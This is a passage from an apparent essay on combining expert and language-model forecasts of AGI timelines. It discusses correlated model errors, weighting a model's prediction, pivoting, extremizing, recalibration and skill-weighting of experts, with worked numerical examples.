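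The 0.77 correlation does not show that the models make the same mistakes, because much of it could reflect how hard the questions were to predict. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and give every question 50%, plus or minus a random 10 points of their own. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, even though they share no bias. A fair comparison with people would need the correlation between their errors on the same questions.

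Other studies support the conclusion that similar models add little. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading language models make highly correlated forecasts. The best combinations mixed accurate models with dissimilar ones, and Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts differed more from the rest. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three language models read each other's forecasts on 202 questions and revised their own. The group's median forecast improved by about 4% when the three were different models with the same information, but did not improve when they were copies of one model.

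Statistical models have the same weakness. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the COVID-19 forecasts that the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined. Combining them reduced error by 34%, but the reduction would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. Most of the models belonged to a few families, and correlations within a family were often above 0.95. Timeline models that all start from METR's time horizons could easily form another such family.

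Spiro also looked for signs that language models had influenced Metaculus forecasters. For 179 questions open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he compared the community's forecast shortly before the release with its forecast about three months later. The community had moved slightly toward the models' forecasts, but this often also meant moving toward the actual outcome. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the community had closed 2.3% of its gap with the models (95% interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

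That result is compatible with forecasters giving the models no weight, or half the weight that SAGE's volunteers gave their model. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also used forecasts that the models made in 2025, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, since their community's Brier score was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161 (lower is better).

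A third finding, more relevant to AI panels, is that before ChatGPT the community tended to overestimate in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. On technology questions, both overestimated by 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing. If so, they share the errors of the people who consult them, and in that case showing a panel a model's forecast harms the panel's accuracy. But the correlation is based on only five categories and disappeared in later data, and the technology category had only 16 questions.

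### Adding the model once

The simplest remedy is to collect unaided forecasts, average them, and combine that average with the model's prediction by formula. If U is the variance of the unaided average's error and the model's error is independent of that error, the best weight on the model's prediction is U / (U + τ²). This formula produced the weights of 0.05 and 0.38 in the table.

Nobody knows U or τ for AGI dates, so the organizer has to choose a weight by judgment. On SAGE, Benjamin and colleagues first gave a model a fixed share, such as a quarter of the crowd's weight. Later they counted a model as up to eight average forecasters, so that it had the most influence when few people had answered.

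Whether it is better to count the model as a fixed number of forecasters or give it a fixed weight depends on how much error the experts share. Counting it as eight forecasters gives it a weight of 0.29 on a panel of 20 but only 0.04 on a panel of 200. That drop makes sense if the larger panel is much more accurate. If the experts share an error of 6 years, the larger panel is not much more accurate and the best weight only falls from 0.38 to 0.36, so a fixed weight is better.

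Giving the model a quarter of the crowd's weight, or 0.2 of the total, works reasonably well in all three cases. The panel's error rises from 1.8 years to 2.1 if there is no shared error, falls from 6.3 to 5.3 if only the experts share one, and stays at 6.3 if the model shares it too.

AI experts have often seen the model before the survey starts. If so, adding it to their forecasts by formula counts it twice. Suppose the model should have a total weight of 0.38 and the experts' forecasts already give it 0.14. The organizer should then add it with a weight of 0.28, because (1 − 0.28) × (1 − 0.14) leaves about 0.62 for the experts' own views. Asking experts which models they know would at least show whether this adjustment is needed.

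### Pivoting away from shared evidence

When experts have all seen the same evidence, the organizer can try to estimate how far it has shifted their average forecast. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed asking each person for her own forecast and her guess of the average of everyone else's. Their method, called pivoting, uses the difference between the two.

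In a hypothetical large panel, every expert has seen a model's date of 2035. Half have no other evidence, so they give 2035 both as their own forecast and as their guess of the others' forecast. The other half also have their own evidence, which varies from person to person but on average points to the true date, 2055. They give that evidence a weight of 0.6 and the model's date a weight of 0.4, so their average forecast is 2047. They expect the rest of the panel to rely more on the model than they do, and their average guess of the others' forecast is 2038.6.

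average forecast: (2035 + 2047) / 2 = 2041
average guess about others: (2035 + 2038.6) / 2 = 2036.8

The simple average is 14 years too early, and adding more experts of both kinds would not change that. The two averages differ by 4.2 years because people with private evidence know that others lack it. Pivoting moves the forecast further in that direction:

minimal pivot: 2041 + 4.2 = 2045.2
neutral pivot: 2041 + 2 × 4.2 = 2049.4

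The full correction is 4.2 years divided by the product of the share of experts with private evidence and the weight they give it. Here that is 4.2 / (0.5 × 0.6) = 14 years, which recovers 2055. An organizer would not know the share or the weight, so she would have to choose a multiple of the difference in advance.

*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) shows why two is a natural limit. If v is that product and the organizer adds ψ times the difference, the remaining bias is the original bias multiplied by (1 − ψv). Since v lies between 0 and 1, a ψ of 2 keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1, so a large panel's adjusted forecast is never worse than its simple average. With a larger ψ, the adjusted forecast could overshoot and end up further from the truth than the simple average. In the example, the multiplier is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, which reduces the bias from 14 years to 5.6.

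Rilling tested the method on 12 existing datasets. The neutral pivot beat the simple average in all of them, and the improvement was significant by a lenient standard (p < 0.1) in 10. The table gives typical errors for five of the 12.

| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
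| Bias of a coin, with some private evidence | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Hardest trivia questions | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| Early-round college basketball games | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The gains range from 27% on the coin task to less than 1% on basketball. Pivoting is unusually suitable for AGI dates because it needs no track record, but it did badly in tests with crowds of about five. Its gains were smaller, and not significant, when everyone with private evidence had the same private evidence, as AI company staff would if they had all seen the same unreleased model. Palley and Soll's coin experiments also showed smaller gains when the true probability was close to 0% or 100%, so pivoting may do little to improve estimates of the chance of AGI in the next year or two.

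A more serious problem is that pivoting assumes private evidence averages out at the truth. People judging a coin have seen real flips of it, but an AI expert's private evidence about AGI may be only a hunch she shares with her colleagues, which pivoting would exaggerate. Pivoting also requires people to guess honestly what others will say. A panelist who remembers last year's published median of 2050 may just enter that, and if the panel has since moved to 2045, the neutral pivot would give 2035 for no good reason.

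*Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) proposes paying forecasters for the accuracy of the crowd's average instead of their own. Forecasters with private evidence then have a reason to overstate it, because the average will otherwise underuse it. In Peker's experiments, people predicted coin flips after seeing 10 shared flips, and some also saw 10 private ones. Those with private flips leaned further toward them when the reward depended on the crowd's accuracy. An organizer could use this scheme for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores but not for AGI dates, because nobody would be paid until the date is known.

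### Making probabilities more or less extreme

Organizers can also adjust probabilities after collecting them. SAGE moved individual forecasts away from 0% and 100%, because individuals tend to be overconfident, and moved combined forecasts back toward 0% or 100%. The second step, called extremizing, can be done by raising the odds to a power greater than 1:

new odds = (old odds)^a

An average underuses evidence when each person holds a different piece. Suppose five experts all start at 50%, and each then sees evidence that raises her forecast to 70%. Their average is 70%, which is correct if all five read the same report. But if their evidence is independent, the combined odds should be (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. For evidence of equal strength with bell-shaped errors, the right exponent for the odds is the effective number of sources.

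| Correlation between the errors in the evidence | Right exponent | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Showing forecasters the same model prediction makes their forecasts more correlated, so an extremizing exponent that worked for unaided forecasts will be too high for aided ones. SAGE's results are consistent with this. Its best method extremized only lightly, and at the start of the season it even made combined forecasts slightly less extreme.

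Extremizing is especially risky for timelines because it narrows the whole distribution. If a panel gives AGI a 10% chance by 2033 and a 90% chance by 2090, squaring the odds (an exponent of 2) changes these to about 1% and 99%. The panel's probability that AGI arrives between those years rises from 80% to 98%, although nobody has learned anything. Experts already tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so an organizer with no evidence about the right exponent should leave it at 1.

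Recalibrating each expert's forecasts is safer. If an expert's 80% ranges on past questions contained the answer only half the time, and her errors follow a bell curve, making the ranges 1.9 times as wide would correct them. Estimating this correction takes dozens of resolved questions per person. With fewer, a single correction can be used for the whole panel. A correction based on one-year forecasts may be too small for a date decades away, but it would at least go in the right direction for most people.

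### Weighting experts by skill

The best-known way to give better forecasters more influence is Roger Cooke's classical model, from risk analysis. Experts answer test questions whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn, giving their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each. Each expert is scored on calibration and on information, meaning how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

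Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so they mostly determine the experts' weights. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1.0 for information, and another scores 0.05 and 2.0, the products are 0.5 and 0.1. The first expert gets 83% of the weight even though her ranges are wider. This weighting discourages the false precision that a displayed date can produce.

SAGE weighted people by past accuracy and gave more weight to those who updated often in small steps and wrote longer explanations with more sources. In a simulation, Benjamin and colleagues repeatedly dropped the worst performers as questions resolved, which improved the combined Brier score from 0.397 to 0.376 with only 61% of the forecasts. Dropping a similar number at random worsened the score slightly, to 0.402.

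Skill weighting does much less to reduce shared error. Peker points out that the bias remains even if the organizer keeps only the experts, because they use the shared evidence too. In the earlier example, 20 experts with individual errors of 8 years and a shared error of 6 years had a combined error of 6.3 years. Replacing them with people who had no individual errors would still leave a combined error of 6 years.

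Like other near-term proxies, test questions about AI favor forecasters who expected the recent fast progress. Adding questions about areas where progress was slow, such as robotics or business adoption, would make the scores depend less on a single trend.

### What an organizer can estimate now

The spread of unaided forecasts reveals σ without any outcomes. It reveals nothing about the shared error, since moving every forecast ten years later would leave the spread unchanged. To estimate the shared part, an organizer needs resolved questions. If individuals' squared errors average 100 on those questions and the squared error of a 20-person average is 39.2, then

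σ² = (100 − 39.2) / (1 − 1/20) = 64
shared error variance = 100 − 64 = 36

Analysts can use the same questions to measure the model's error and how it correlates with the panel's error. All these figures describe short-range forecasts, so applying them to AGI dates takes judgment, but it is better informed than choosing a weight with no data.

| Correction | What it needs | Possible before AGI dates resolve? |
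|---|---|---|
| Adding the model once | A weight on the model | Yes, with a weight from judgment or short-range questions |
| Pivoting | Each expert's guess about the others | Yes, with no outcomes at all |
| Recalibrating individuals | Their past ranges and the outcomes | Only with short-range questions |
| Extremizing the average | An exponent that fits the amount of shared evidence | Only with short-range questions, and risky |
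| Weighting by skill | Scored test questions | Yes, if skill on the test questions carries over |
| Paying for the crowd's accuracy | The outcome | No |

Adding the model once is the easiest option to defend, because it keeps the unaided forecasts intact and lets anyone who disagrees with the weight change it. An organizer can add the pivoting question with little extra work and report the pivoted date beside the simple average. If the two dates are far apart, she should ask the experts which evidence they think everyone else is relying on before she trusts either one.
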